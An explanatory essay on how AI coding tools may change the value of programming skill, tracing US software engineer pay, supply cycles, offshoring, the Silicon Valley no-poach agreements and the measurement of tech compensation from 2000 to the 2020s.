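# How AI Coding Tools Change the Value of Programming Skill, and How Scarce That Skill Has Been Since 2000

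## What determines the price of programming skill

Software engineers write programs for a living, along with a good deal of other work, and how much American employers value them has varied widely since 2000. AI systems can now write code too. A coding assistant suggests code or answers questions while a person writes the program. A coding agent carries out a programming task over many steps, editing files and running commands itself. Economists and engineers disagree about whether such tools make a highly skilled programmer worth more or less to an employer. They disagree partly about the facts, most of which come from the United States, and partly because people use "value" and "pay" to mean several different things.

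### Usefulness and scarcity

In Noema's *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, the MIT economist David Autor defines expertise as the knowledge or competency that a particular task requires. He argues that it earns a premium only if it is both necessary for some objective and relatively scarce. Scarcity here means that few people can do a job compared with how much of it employers want done at the going wage. A skill can therefore be difficult and rare, like reading Hittite fluently, and still not earn a good salary because hardly any employers want it.

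Autor and Neil Thompson, also at MIT, illustrated this idea for a class of students in *Expertise* (2026) by comparing two American jobs. The median crossing guard earns $36,370 a year, and the median air traffic controller earns $137,380. Both jobs are useful and consist of preventing collisions, but most adults could start as a crossing guard next week, while very few could direct aircraft.

A new technology can make workers more productive and also end the scarcity of people who can do their job. Autor and Thompson's 2026 lecture, *Beyond Job Displacement*, gives the example of inventory clerks. Handheld scanners and inventory software took over the tracking and pricing that once required training and left mostly counting and stocking, so far more people could do the job. According to *Expertise*, the journal article behind the lecture, the number of US stock and inventory clerks rose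 from 538,000 in 1980 to 1.48 million in 2018, while their real hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

For accounting clerks, by contrast, software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified. Their hourly pay rose 39% and their numbers fell 32%. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the jobs may have disappeared because firms already had all the accounting they wanted. Pay and employment for programmers could follow the pattern of either group of clerks, and the pattern could differ among programmers.

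### Why supply responds late

High pay attracts newcomers, which eventually makes a skill less scarce. In engineering this takes years. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* describes this process, drawing on work the economist Richard Freeman published in 1976.

When demand for engineers jumps, as it did when the US government set up NASA in 1958, employers compete for the engineers who already exist. Pay rises sharply, and employers complain of a "shortage". More students then enroll, in numbers that make sense at the high wage, and graduate about four years later. Employers will hire that many only at a lower wage, so pay drops and people start to talk of a "glut". Enrollment then falls, and four years later engineers are in short supply again. These swings shrink if enrollment reacts less strongly to pay than hiring does; otherwise they grow. On a supply-and-demand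 diagram, shrinking swings trace a path that winds inward like a spider's web.

Kuehn and Salzman add that the first jump in pay can be so steep because firms cannot easily find substitutes for engineering skills while they wait. Immigration shortens the wait. The National Academies note that since the United States expanded temporary skilled-worker visas in 1990, the number of engineers can adjust within about a year, which makes the cycles faster and the pay swings smaller. People who learn to program without a degree presumably also help the supply adjust faster.

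Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that enrollment is very sensitive to career prospects, and that a model in which students partly forecast future demand fits the American data reasonably well. The simple story instead assumes that students expect today's pay to last. Foresight should dampen the cycle, but it does little for students when hardly anyone forecast the change.

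Computer science has just been through something like this. According to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), enrollment in four-year programs in the United States rose from 148,886 students in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell to 206,442 in 2025. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows a further drop of 12.4% at four-year colleges this fall.

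Graduations still reflect the boom. A fixed group of 83 academic units that the Computing Research Association (CRA) tracks awarded a record 32,266 computer science bachelor's degrees in 2025, up 12.8% from the year before. The number of new majors at those units fell 12.9%. So the supply of new graduates peaked, or came close to it, after enrollment of new majors had begun to fall. One graduate MarketWatch interviewed was a high-school senior in 2022, finished a computer science degree in 2026, and now works as a fast-food cashier while looking for a web development job.

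The head of that college told MarketWatch that falling enrollment could eventually create a shortage of qualified graduates. Such a shortage would be the next stage of the cobweb cycle, and it may well come. But in the cobweb model, demand jumps once and then stays at its new level. If AI tools keep changing what employers want, demand will shift again before students choosing a major today graduate.

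### What software engineers do besides typing code

Employers hire engineers to produce working software, and writing code is one part of that work. *Software engineer career levels*, a post by a former Amazon engineer on End of Line Blog, uses the example of a large website adding login with Google, Microsoft or Apple accounts to show how much other work is involved.

First, somebody has to decide what the business wants. An engineer then reads the outside companies' documentation, perhaps builds a rough prototype, and writes a design that covers whether to build one new service or three, what data to store, and what happens under heavy traffic. Colleagues criticize the design. Another team, which owns the existing login system, must agree to change it. A group of engineers writes most of the code only after these steps. In code review, other engineers read each change before accepting it,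 and tests check that the program behaves as intended. The company then releases the new version to users and operates it, which means watching for errors and slow responses and repairing what breaks for as long as the feature exists.

Estimates of how much of the week developers spend coding vary widely. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in the summer of 2024 and split their work into sixteen activities. Coding took about 11% of the week, communication and meetings 12%, debugging (finding and fixing faults) 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing code 5%. The figures are self-reported, and only 8% of the developers invited responded. All of them worked at one company, during a security drive that may have made their weeks atypical.

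The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported spending 29% of their time writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. Microsoft puts the industry figure at roughly 15% for new code, or 25–30% with testing and debugging included. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares several such studies and attributes most of the disagreement to how the question was asked. The share can exceed 60% if "coding" includes debugging, refactoring (tidying up existing code) and similar work.

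The share of the week spent coding limits how much faster coding can raise output. If coding takes 11% of the week and a tool makes it instantaneous, the engineer can get through about 12% more work (1 divided by 0.89). If coding takes 29%, the gain is about 41%. At 60%, output rises to two and a half times its previous level. In the low cases, the other stages become the bottleneck, the part of production that limits output when the rest speeds up. These figures assume that AI speeds up only coding, but developers in the 2026 field study already used it for tests and debugging almost as often as for writing code.

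### Junior, senior and staff engineers

Large technology firms sort engineers into levels, and pay rises with the level. The levels differ mainly in how vague a problem the firm can assign to an engineer.

A junior, or entry-level, engineer usually has less than three years of experience and works on tasks that someone else has defined. Dropbox's *IC1 Software Engineer*, which describes the company's most junior level, refers to "defined tasks" and "problems with defined solutions". The End of Line Blog gives the example of making a database store a second email address for each customer. A mid-level engineer would build the whole feature: the storage, the page where users type the address, and a way to use it for resetting a password. Mid-level engineers write the most code, according to the blog.

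Senior engineers, typically with five or more years of experience, run projects too big for one person, such as a new login system. They still write code, often the hardest parts, but they also plan, negotiate with other teams and train juniors. In its *Engineering Career Framework*, GitLab expects them to deliver work even when the requirements are unclear.

Staff engineer is commonly the first level above senior. O'Reilly's *What Would You Say You Do Here?*, a chapter from a book about the role, treats a move from staff engineer to manager as a sideways step. The title means different things at different firms. Dropbox's *IC5 Staff Reliability Engineer* describes someone who sets multi-year technical strategy for several teams, while a staff engineer at GitLab generally leads within one team. Amazon has no staff level at all. Comparing "staff" pay across companies therefore takes some caution.

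The levels also complicate any claim that AI automates programmers' expertise. Autor and Thompson point out that the same task can be expert work in one job and routine in another. One of their examples is basic coding, which is specialized expertise for a junior developer but perhaps a chore for a senior one. A tool that takes over basic coding replaces much of the expertise a junior developer is paid for, but may only save a senior developer time.

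### Four quantities that people confuse

"Programmer pay" in a headline could mean the average pay of everyone who holds a programming job, or it could mean the skill premium, which is how much more a skilled worker earns than a less skilled one, usually as a percentage. The spread of pay at the top is the gap between the best-paid engineers and ordinary senior ones. The number of jobs does not measure pay, though people often treat it as if it did.

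A hypothetical firm employs ten engineers, buys an AI coding tool, and a year later employs six.

| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Junior engineers | 6 at $100,000 | 2 at $100,000 |
| Senior engineers | 3 at $150,000 | 3 at $140,000 |
| Staff engineers | 1 at $200,000 | 1 at $280,000 |
| Average pay | $125,000 | $150,000 |
| Skill premium, senior over junior | 50% | 40% |
| Spread at the top, staff pay ÷ senior pay | 1.33 | 2 |
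| Jobs | 10 | 6 |

Average pay rose 20%, even though the juniors got no raise, the seniors took a cut and four people lost their jobs. If the staff engineer's salary had stayed at $200,000, the average would still have risen to about $137,000, nearly half of the actual increase, because the firm cut its lowest-paid people. If the firm had instead kept everyone on their old salaries and hired ten more juniors, the average would have fallen to $112,500.

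Layoffs can also raise the median, the figure in the middle of the list. In the invented firm, they raise it from $100,000 to $140,000. People like the median because a few huge packages can't pull it upward, as Gergely (2023) explains in *Compensation at Publicly Traded Tech Companies*. If five employees earn $100,000, $125,000, $150,000, $300,000 and $450,000, the average is $225,000 but the median is $150,000. Another problem with company-wide medians is that the person in the middle may not be an engineer. Amazon's median employee received $34,195 in 2022, and Gergely suspects this was a warehouse worker.

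### The productivity ceiling and the pay ceiling

The productivity ceiling is the most that a highly skilled engineer can produce with the available tools. Enthusiasts for AI tools are describing this ceiling when they point, as they often do, to what an excellent engineer can now build alone. The pay ceiling is the most that employers will pay such an engineer, and it depends on what else they could do with the money.

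Suppose that before the firm bought anything, its staff engineer's work brought in $500,000 a year, and a senior engineer in the same job would have brought in $400,000 for a salary of $150,000. The firm should have paid the staff engineer at most $250,000, which is the senior engineer's salary plus the extra $100,000 of output. At any higher salary, it would have done better to employ the senior engineer.

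Now a tool doubles the staff engineer's output to $1 million. If it also raises the senior's to $950,000, the difference between them shrinks to $50,000 and, with the senior's salary unchanged, the pay ceiling drops to $200,000. If it raises the senior's output only to $600,000, the difference grows to $400,000 and the pay ceiling rises to $550,000. An engineer whose output has doubled with AI therefore can't tell from that alone whether their pay will rise or fall. It also depends on how much AI raised everyone else's output, and on whether the employer's alternative is still a person or an agent working with little supervision.

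Actual pay can sit well under the ceiling. An employer who faces no rival bids has little reason to go near it.

### Salary, bonus and stock

Total compensation at a large technology firm consists of a base salary, a cash bonus, and stock. Companies usually hand over the stock in portions over several years, so its value depends on how the share price changes during that time. An engineer with a $180,000 salary, a $20,000 year-end bonus, and $150,000 of stock a year has total compensation of $350,000. If the share price doubles, that rises to $500,000 with no change in salary.

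The main official source on pay by occupation, a survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), would miss nearly half of the first figure and all of the increase. According to the BLS methods handbook, *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, the survey counts base pay, commissions and production bonuses, which reward output above a quota, but leaves out other bonuses. *OES Pay Terms*, an older glossary for the employers who fill in the form, explicitly tells them to exclude stock. A more recent BLS technical note has the same rule on bonuses.

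The survey also measures top salaries imprecisely. In the 2019–2020 rounds, most employers reported wages in twelve bands, the highest being "$239,200 and over", so salaries of $240,000 and $900,000 were recorded in the same band. BLS also pools three years of responses for each set of estimates, so a sudden change in pay shows up only gradually. Other official series differ in which parts of pay and which workers they cover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Selected Official Wage Measures*.

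Leaving out stock does not affect the survey's count of jobs. It lowers its average for programmer pay, but only somewhat, because many programmers work for employers that grant little or no stock. The survey is close to useless for measuring the spread of pay at the top, where stock can be a large part of the package.

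## Flat pay and secret hiring agreements, 2000 to 2010

American programmers' pay rose steeply in the late 1990s and then barely changed for about a decade. Employers complained of a shortage for much of that time, but critics replied that a real shortage would have raised wages. An antitrust case later revealed that some of the best-known employers had secretly agreed not to compete for staff.

### The dot-com bust

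Between 1995 and 2000, investors put about $65 billion of venture capital into Silicon Valley, and its high-tech industries added roughly 172,000 jobs. Internet stocks then collapsed, and the Nasdaq, a stock index heavy with technology companies, fell from 5,132 in March 2000 to 1,108 in October 2002.

*Crash and reboot* (Mann and Luo, 2010) covers the crash in Silicon Valley, where high-tech industries had lost 140,400 jobs by 2004, more than a quarter of the total. Average pay there had fallen 15.8% after inflation, from $120,064 to $101,057. In the rest of the country, high-tech industries lost 13% of their jobs, but average pay fell only 1.2%.

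Stock options probably explain some of that gap. Mann and Luo's wage figures include them, unlike the BLS occupational survey, and options were a large part of what people earned at the peak. Their figures also cover everyone in these industries, including people who made chips and computers, so an ordinary programmer's salary may have fallen by much less.

Pay and employment recovered only slowly after 2004. In 2008, real pay in Silicon Valley high tech was still 13.5% below its 2000 level, and employment was still down by a fifth. Yet BLS also reported that average pay in the region's high-tech industries grew by nearly 36% between 2001 and 2008. That comparison starts a year later, after the peak, and apparently doesn't adjust for inflation. A small change in the starting year can greatly change the pay trend for this decade.

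### Offshoring and the empty classrooms

Offshoring, which means moving work to a lower-wage country, gave programmers a second reason to worry. At a symposium held around 2004, the chip executive Jack Harding said that a software startup had no chance with investors unless it planned to have a team in India, because it would be paying engineers $125,000 a year in Silicon Valley when comparable ones cost $25,000 in Bangalore (National Research Council, *Software, Growth, and the Future of the U.S. Economy*, 2006). If he was right, programming was becoming a commodity, which customers buy from whoever is cheapest.

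Measured job losses from offshoring were much smaller than feared. *Globalization and Offshoring of Software*, a 2006 Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) report by Aspray, Mayadas and Vardi, put them at 2 to 3% of the information technology (IT) workforce a year. Some forecasts had 12 to 14 million American jobs of all kinds at risk over 15 years, which the report treated as an upper limit at best. It also found that the United States had more IT jobs than at the height of the boom.

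*How Offshoring Affects IT Workers* reports an even lower figure, based on a 2007 survey of more than 6,000 American employees. About 8% of IT workers said they had ever been displaced by offshoring. That was twice the rate for other workers, but it comes to only about 1% a year if offshoring began in earnest in 2000, and 10 to 15% of IT staff left their jobs each year anyway. Programming was more likely to be sent abroad than systems analysis, which involves more dealing with people. Among the roughly 15% of employers that offshored any work, over 30% sent programming or software development, and 15.5% sent systems analysis. The survey did not measure how offshoring affected the wages of people who kept their jobs, and a credible threat to move the work could have held those down too.

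The share of American freshmen planning to major in computer science fell by 70% between 2000 and 2005, according to CRA's *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07* (2008). At departments that grant doctorates, the number of new computer science majors dropped from 15,958 in the fall of 2000 to 7,915 in the fall of 2007. Interest in the major among freshman women fell earlier and further, by 80% between 1998 and 2004, according to CRA's *Interest in CS as a Major Drops Among Incoming Freshmen* (2005).

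Degrees fell only after a delay, as the cobweb model predicts. Students who had chosen the subject during the boom kept graduating in growing numbers until 2003–04, well after the jobs had started to disappear. Bachelor's degrees at those departments then fell 43% in three years.

The slow return of students is harder to explain. The computer scientist Eric Roberts writes in Stanford University's *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?* that the industry was hiring at its pre-crash rate again by 2004, but student numbers did not rise much until after 2007. He blames a widespread belief that computing jobs would soon be automated or sent abroad. Some academics shared this belief. In 2008 Stephen Andriole, a professor at Villanova University, predicted a decline in programming jobs and asked whether universities should go on producing more programmers. Students seem to have tried to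 forecast demand, as they do in Ryoo and Rosen's model, but their forecast was wrong.

### Was there a shortage?

Wayne Rosing of Google told the same symposium that "there just aren't enough good people". Google had received 35,000 résumés in 2003 and hired about 300 people from them. John Sargent of the Department of Commerce pointed out that unemployment was at record highs in almost all IT occupations. Rosing replied that he meant computer scientists, particularly those with master's degrees and doctorates, not IT workers in general. Both men could have been right, since a firm as selective as Google can be short of suitable candidates while thousands of programmers are out of work.

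The argument continued in 2012, when Microsoft published a report warning of a shortage. Microsoft expected 120,000 computing job openings a year that required a degree, but only about 40,000 new computer science graduates. It also noted that unemployment in computer-related occupations was 3.4%, below the 4% that people usually call full employment. It wanted Congress to add 20,000 temporary visas a year for foreign graduates in technical fields, along with 20,000 green cards.

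Daniel Costa replied that November in *STEM labor shortages?*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that often sides with labor. Many people in computing jobs have no computer science degree, so counting only those degrees greatly understates the supply of workers. Even among software engineers, only 41% had one in 2003. The 4% unemployment benchmark is for the whole workforce, but the rate in computing occupations is closer to 2% in good times.

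Costa's main evidence was pay. Among workers in computer and mathematical occupations with at least a bachelor's degree, the average hourly wage rose from $37.27 in 2000 to $39.24 in 2011, in 2012 dollars. That is an increase of 5.3%, or less than half a percent a year. Costa argued that employers desperate for workers would have bid wages up sharply.

The choice of years helps Costa's case, because 2000 was the top of a boom and 2011 came soon after a deep recession. Salon (2006) published a quotation saying that IT wages had grown about 4% a year since 1999, double the rate of inflation. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Guestworkers in the high-skill U.S. labor market* (2013), by Hal Salzman, Daniel Kuehn and Lindsay Lowell, looked at the years in between and found a pattern that the endpoints can't explain. From about 2004, unemployment among IT workers fell, as it would if demand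 were recovering, but wage growth did not resume.

Salzman, Kuehn and Lowell also gave examples of how pay and graduate numbers rise in a real shortage. IT salaries rose 22% between 1998 and 2002, and the number of computer science graduates doubled between 1998 and 2004. When oil companies ran short of petroleum engineers in the mid-2000s, pay offers to new graduates rose 71% in five years and the number of graduates more than doubled. They argued that after the bust, IT employers could hire temporary foreign workers at wages too low to draw many more Americans into the field. They estimated that the number of these workers available for IT jobs in 2011 equaled 28% to 47% of the number of college graduates who started an IT job that year. On this account, flat pay explains why students avoided computer science, whether or not they were misinformed about offshoring.

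HuffPost's *Don't Believe the Naysayers* defended employers, citing job postings in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that outnumbered unemployed professionals in those fields by nearly two to one in 2009–2012. Postings are weak evidence, though, because it is hard to tell from them whether the employer is offering enough money.

*The STEM Crisis is Real* (2013), by Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, made two better points. First, the average combined rising wages for software developers with falling wages for the less skilled workers classed as programmers. Second, a hospital that needs nurses has to pay the local wage, but a software company that raises American pay too far loses business to competitors abroad. So wages could stay flat even while employers wanted more workers.

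The second point is plausible, but it concedes much of the critics' case. If firms could get the work done in India, the skill was scarce in the United States but much less scarce in the market that set its price. The first point is a stronger reply to the critics, because an average for all computing jobs can't show whether the most skilled engineers were hard to find.

### The no-poach agreements

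Those engineers' employers had meanwhile found a way to avoid bidding for them. California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor (Fortune, 2015), so an engineer in Silicon Valley could quit and join a rival. Recruiters there relied heavily on "cold calling", or approaching people who had jobs and hadn't applied for another. Someone who gets such a call learns what other firms would pay and can use the offer to ask for a raise.

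By 2005, Apple and Adobe executives had agreed not to cold call each other's employees, according to the Justice Department's 2010 complaint. Apple reached similar agreements with Google and Pixar, and Google reached one with Intel. Google also promised not to approach Intuit's employees. Companies kept "Do Not Call" lists for their recruiters. None of the agreements was limited to a particular type of job, location or joint project.

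Lucasfilm and Pixar had a stricter agreement, dating from the 1980s, that also required each firm to notify the other before making an offer to someone who had applied unprompted, and ruled out bidding wars. Conversable Economist's *The Silicon Valley No-Poach Conspiracy* (2025) summarizes research by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Ruth Zheng, who count more than forty participating firms over three decades, with Apple's Steve Jobs at the center.

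Executives enforced the agreements personally. When a Google recruiter approached an Apple employee, Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt. Schmidt wrote back that the recruiter would be fired within the hour, and Jobs replied with a smiley face.

A whistleblower prompted the Justice Department to investigate in early 2009. The press reported the investigation that June, and the firms abandoned the agreements around the end of the year. In September 2010 the department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar, and settled with them the same day. The settlement barred them for five years from any agreement that restrained competition for employees. Lucasfilm and eBay settled separately with the Justice Department. No executive faced criminal charges. Employees brought a class action in 2011, and the companies eventually paid $435 million, including $415 million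 from Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel.

Google maintained that there was "no evidence that our policy hindered hiring or affected wages", according to eWeek's *Google, Apple, Others Lift No Poaching Ban*. The Technology Policy Institute's *Antitrust and High-Tech* said the effect was probably small, because engineers could still apply to the other firms themselves.

### What the agreements cost engineers

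The economist Matthew Gibson tested this in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (2024), using salaries that employees had reported to Glassdoor, a website where people post their pay and rate their employers. He used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by an event, here the end of the agreements, with the change in an unaffected group. The affected group worked at eight firms: Adobe, Apple, eBay, Google, Intel, Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar. The comparison group worked at other technology and film companies, most often Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco. The agreements ended when they did because of the investigation, not because of anything happening to pay.

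Gibson found that the agreements had lowered salaries at the colluding firms by 5.6% on average. Gibson's *Policy Brief* (2021), an earlier summary of the research, reports that the gap began to close after 2009 and was gone by 2012. Stock bonuses were also roughly 40% lower in that summary, although few people reported them. Employees at the colluding firms rated their pay worse while the agreements lasted, but rated senior leadership about the same, presumably because they didn't know about the agreements.

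Gibson's estimate of total losses starts with the affected workers' earnings, which the employees' expert witness in the class action put at $52 billion. If that was 5.6% less than they should have received, the proper total was about $55.1 billion. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* gives the loss as at least $3.1 billion, or around $28,000 per worker over five years. The companies paid back about 14% of it. The true loss was probably larger, because the calculation leaves out stock.

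The 5.6% estimate could be too high or too low. Gibson's data begin in 2007, when the agreements were already in force, so nobody can use them to check whether pay at the two groups of firms moved together beforehand. Apple and Google were thriving after 2009 and might have raised salaries faster than Cisco anyway, which would make the estimate too high. But Posner and Zheng list Microsoft, a main comparison firm, among the participants in the wider conspiracy. If agreements also held down pay there, Gibson's method would tend to understate the damage.

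### Reading scarcity from pay

After the agreements ended, engineers' salaries at Apple and Google rose by about 6% relative to those at other technology firms, even though ending the agreements did not make these engineers more skilled or scarcer. Pay therefore reflects how hard employers compete as well as how scarce a skill is. The critics' rule that a shortage must raise wages holds only where employers are free and willing to bid for workers.

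But the agreements can't explain the flat national average. The expert witness counted about 109,000 affected workers, while some 1.8 million graduates worked in computing occupations in 2003. Even if all the affected workers were among those graduates, restoring their lost salary would have added only about 0.4% to average pay, or some 15 cents to Costa's $39.24 an hour. The effect would be larger if forty firms took part, or if rivals could pay less because Google did, but it would have to be many times larger to produce a raise like the one petroleum engineers got.

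The critics were probably right that flat pay for ordinary programmers meant employers could find enough of them, at home or abroad. Flat pay is much weaker evidence of a sufficient supply of the engineers Google and Apple most wanted, because their pay understated their scarcity. Part of the rise in their pay over the following decade came from employers bidding for them again.

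## The boom in software pay, 2011 to 2021

Engineers at a few dozen American technology companies became very well paid in the 2010s. Dan Luu, an engineer who writes about the industry, wrote in *Is dev compensation bimodal?* that a senior engineer at a high-paying firm made $350,000 a year in total compensation, and that "senior" could mean three years out of school. Official wage statistics for the same decade show hardly any boom. The two sources cover different groups of programmers and include different parts of their pay.

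### The official pay series

In 2011 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) divided software developers into those who wrote applications, such as a payroll program, and those who wrote systems software, such as an operating system. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* gave average annual pay of $92,080 for applications developers, and BLS reported $100,420 for systems developers. The average for the two groups together, weighted by the number of jobs, was about $95,600. By May 2017 the BLS averages had risen to $106,710 for applications developers and $111,780 for systems developers.

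For May 2019 and May 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined developers with software testers, who earn less, in a single figure. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2022) separated them again, so the table shows 2021 both ways. The last column uses the consumer price index, which rose about 19% over the decade.

| May | Group | Jobs | Average wage | In 2021 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
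| 2011 | Developers | 926,930 | $95,600 | $113,800 |
| 2017 | Developers | 1,243,820 | $108,300 | $119,100 |
| 2021 | Developers | 1,364,180 | $121,000 | $121,000 |
| 2019 | Developers and testers | 1,406,870 | $111,600 | $117,300 |
| 2020 | Developers and testers | 1,476,800 | $114,300 | $120,000 |
| 2021 | Developers and testers | 1,554,300 | $118,100 | $118,100 |

Developers' average pay rose 6.3% after inflation over ten years, or about 0.6% a year. That is hardly faster than the growth Daniel Costa found for computing graduates between 2000 and 2011, which he took as evidence that there was no shortage. The slight fall in the year to May 2021 probably means little, because BLS changed its estimation method that year and inflation had just jumped to 5%.

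BLS separately counts "computer programmers", who work from specifications that developers draw up. In 2011 there were 320,100 of them, earning $76,010 on average. By 2021 there were 152,610, and their average pay was $96,650, up 6.7% after inflation. Average pay for programmers and developers combined rose by about 10% after inflation, more than in either group, because a growing share held the better-paid developer jobs. Some of that shift may reflect people doing the same work under a new title.

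The total number of developer and programmer jobs grew by 22%, or about 270,000. Employers filled the new jobs without raising average wages much, so ordinary programming skill was probably not getting much scarcer. It was still valuable. In 2021 the median developer earned $58.05 an hour, compared with $22.00 for the median American worker.

Pay also became more unequal. According to BLS, people in computer and mathematical jobs around San Jose, in Silicon Valley, earned $53.26 an hour in May 2011 and $73.87 in May 2021. That was 41% more than the national average for those jobs in 2011 and 54% more in 2021. Adjusted for inflation, their pay rose 16% over the decade, compared with 6% for those jobs nationally. Between 2011 and 2017, applications developers at the 90th percentile, who earn more than nine in ten of their peers, got a real raise of about 8%, while those at the 10th percentile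 got almost none.

### Total compensation, and what each source misses

None of those figures includes stock, but the pay figures in company filings do. A rule issued in 2015 requires American public companies to publish the total compensation of their median employee. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $197,274 for 2017 and $295,884 for 2021, an increase of about 36% after inflation. Facebook reported $240,430 for 2017 and $292,785 for 2021, an increase of about 10% after inflation.

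Gergely Orosz, who compared a hundred such filings for 2022, thinks the median employee at Google or Facebook could well be a software engineer, unlike at Amazon. But the medians cover staff worldwide, so they can change when a company hires more salespeople or opens an office in India.

The usual source for engineers' pay is Levels.fyi, a website where people anonymously report their pay, employer and level. *Analysis of compensation, level, and experience details of 19k tech workers* (2020) examined 18,800 of these reports and found median pay of $195,000. For software engineers, the median ranged from about $160,000 at entry level to around $500,000 at the top level.

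People choose whether to report their pay to Levels.fyi, though, and about 40% of the reports came from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Suppose that engineers at five such firms earn $250,000, that all other engineers earn $120,000, and that the five firms employ 5% of all engineers. The true average is $126,500. If the five firms supply 40% of the reports, the website's average is $172,000, even if every report is accurate. Selection can also lower the website's average. Luu suspects that the highest earners often keep quiet because they don't want to seem boastful. Levels.fyi is therefore much better for finding out what Google pays at a given level than what programmers in general earn.

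The sources also differ in how they treat changes in the share price. Suppose an engineer joins a company on a salary of $150,000, with a $20,000 bonus and 4,000 shares. The shares are worth $100 each on the first day, or $400,000 in total. At the end of each of the first four years, 1,000 shares vest, meaning the engineer can sell them. The share price doubles to $200 during the first year and stays there.

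| Annual pay according to | First year | Each of the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's bank account, before tax | $370,000 | $370,000 |
| The original offer, as reported to Levels.fyi | $270,000 | $270,000 |
| The company's filing, if this is the median employee | $570,000 | $170,000 |
| The BLS survey | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The filing lists the whole grant in the year the company makes it, valued at that day's price, so it leaves out the doubling. Over four years, the engineer receives $400,000 more than the amount agreed at the start.

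A colleague hired a year later for the same job, also with $400,000 of stock, gets only 2,000 shares and earns $270,000 a year. The first engineer earns $100,000 more because the share price rose, not because of skill. A rival can't easily hire the first engineer away, because three-quarters of the engineer's shares have yet to vest and are now worth $600,000. The rival has to make up for those unvested shares, so a rising share price at one company raises the offers that others must make.

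Stock matters most at senior levels. In the 2020 Levels.fyi data, salaries and bonuses rose only a little from one level to the next, while stock rose the most. Smith (2022), in *Are tech workers going to be paid much less now?*, also noted that larger pay packages tend to include a higher share of stock. Stock can also lose value. Many Uber engineers received stock valued at $48 a share before the company went public in 2019, but it was trading at $30 by the time they could sell.

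### Did pay split into tiers?

Luu wondered whether programmers' pay was splitting into two groups, as American lawyers' pay had. In 1991 the median first-year lawyer earned $40,000, and progressively fewer earned higher salaries, up to about $90,000. By 2000 the distribution was bimodal, with peaks at around $40,000 and $125,000. After inflation, lawyers at the lower peak were earning about as much as before, and the gains had gone to those at the upper peak.

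For programmers, Luu had only about 100 pay reports from new graduates, collected in 2015 from a Facebook group for people who enjoy programming contests. Pay ranged from $50,000 to $250,000, with little gap in the middle. Luu guessed that pay was spreading out but not splitting into two groups. Top law firms pay all their first-year lawyers the same salary and match whichever firm pays most, which produces a sharp peak in the distribution of pay, while technology firms negotiate case by case.

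The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Trimodal Nature of Software Engineering Salaries in the Netherlands and Europe* (2021) sorts employers into three groups by whom they compete with for staff. Orosz, who wrote it, had been a hiring manager at Uber in Amsterdam. In the first group, a supermarket chain's computing department compares its pay with other local supermarkets and offers a senior engineer €50,000–75,000. Employers that compare themselves with every company in the area offer €75,000–125,000. Those that compete across a region or worldwide, such as Uber and Amazon, offer €125,000–250,000 or more.

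Engineers in one group of employers often did not know what another group paid. Average senior pay at Uber's Amsterdam office rose from €110,000 in 2015 to between €170,000 and €230,000 in 2020. A 2021 salary report still listed pay for the city's most experienced engineers as €60,000.

American evidence came later. In *Trimodal Nature of Tech Compensation in the US, UK and India*, Gergely Orosz (2025) analyzed 5,601 entry-level pay reports from Levels.fyi and found two peaks, at $100,000–110,000 and $170,000–180,000. Luu's sample was too small to show this gap. Orosz then tagged the companies by hand and again arrived at three groups: ordinary employers, the big public technology companies, and a top group of hedge funds and successful private startups.

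The case for two peaks is stronger than the case for three. Sorting employers into three kinds will produce three different averages whether or not the pay distribution has three peaks. Self-selection is less of a problem for identifying peaks than for calculating averages. An excess of reports from Google makes the upper peak look too tall, but doesn't move it to $175,000. The reports date from well after the boom, so they show where pay ended up but not when it split.

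The tiers show how much pay depends on the employer. At ordinary American employers, the median package was $105,000 for entry-level engineers and $180,000 for senior ones, a skill premium of 71%. Among engineers with five to ten years of experience, the best-paying big technology companies offered nearly twice as much as the best-paying ordinary employers. Changing employer could therefore raise an engineer's pay more than advancing from junior to senior. Orosz knew a Dutch engineer who left a job paying about $94,000 in the Netherlands for one paying $350,000 at Lyft, the American ride-hailing company, presumably without a comparable increase in skill.

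### Small differences in skill and billions of users

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) gives economists' standard explanation for very high pay at the top of a profession. The explanation rests on two conditions. The first is that buyers can't make up for lower quality by buying more, as when several mediocre surgeons can't replace one excellent surgeon. The second is that a seller can serve many more buyers at little extra cost, as a singer does by making a recording.

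A simplified version shows how these conditions turn a small difference in talent into a larger difference in income. Suppose buyers pay a price p proportional to the quality of the work, and the seller chooses the number of buyers, n. Serving them costs n²/2, so each additional buyer costs more than the last. Profit is pn − n²/2, which reaches its maximum of p²/2 when n = p. A seller whose work is 10% better therefore charges 10% more, serves 10% more buyers, and earns 21% more.

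The effect is larger when it costs less to serve additional buyers. If a 1% higher price makes it worthwhile to serve e% more buyers, profit is proportional to p^(1 + e), where p is the price. In the example above, e is 1. If e is 9, a seller who is 10% better earns about 2.6 times as much.

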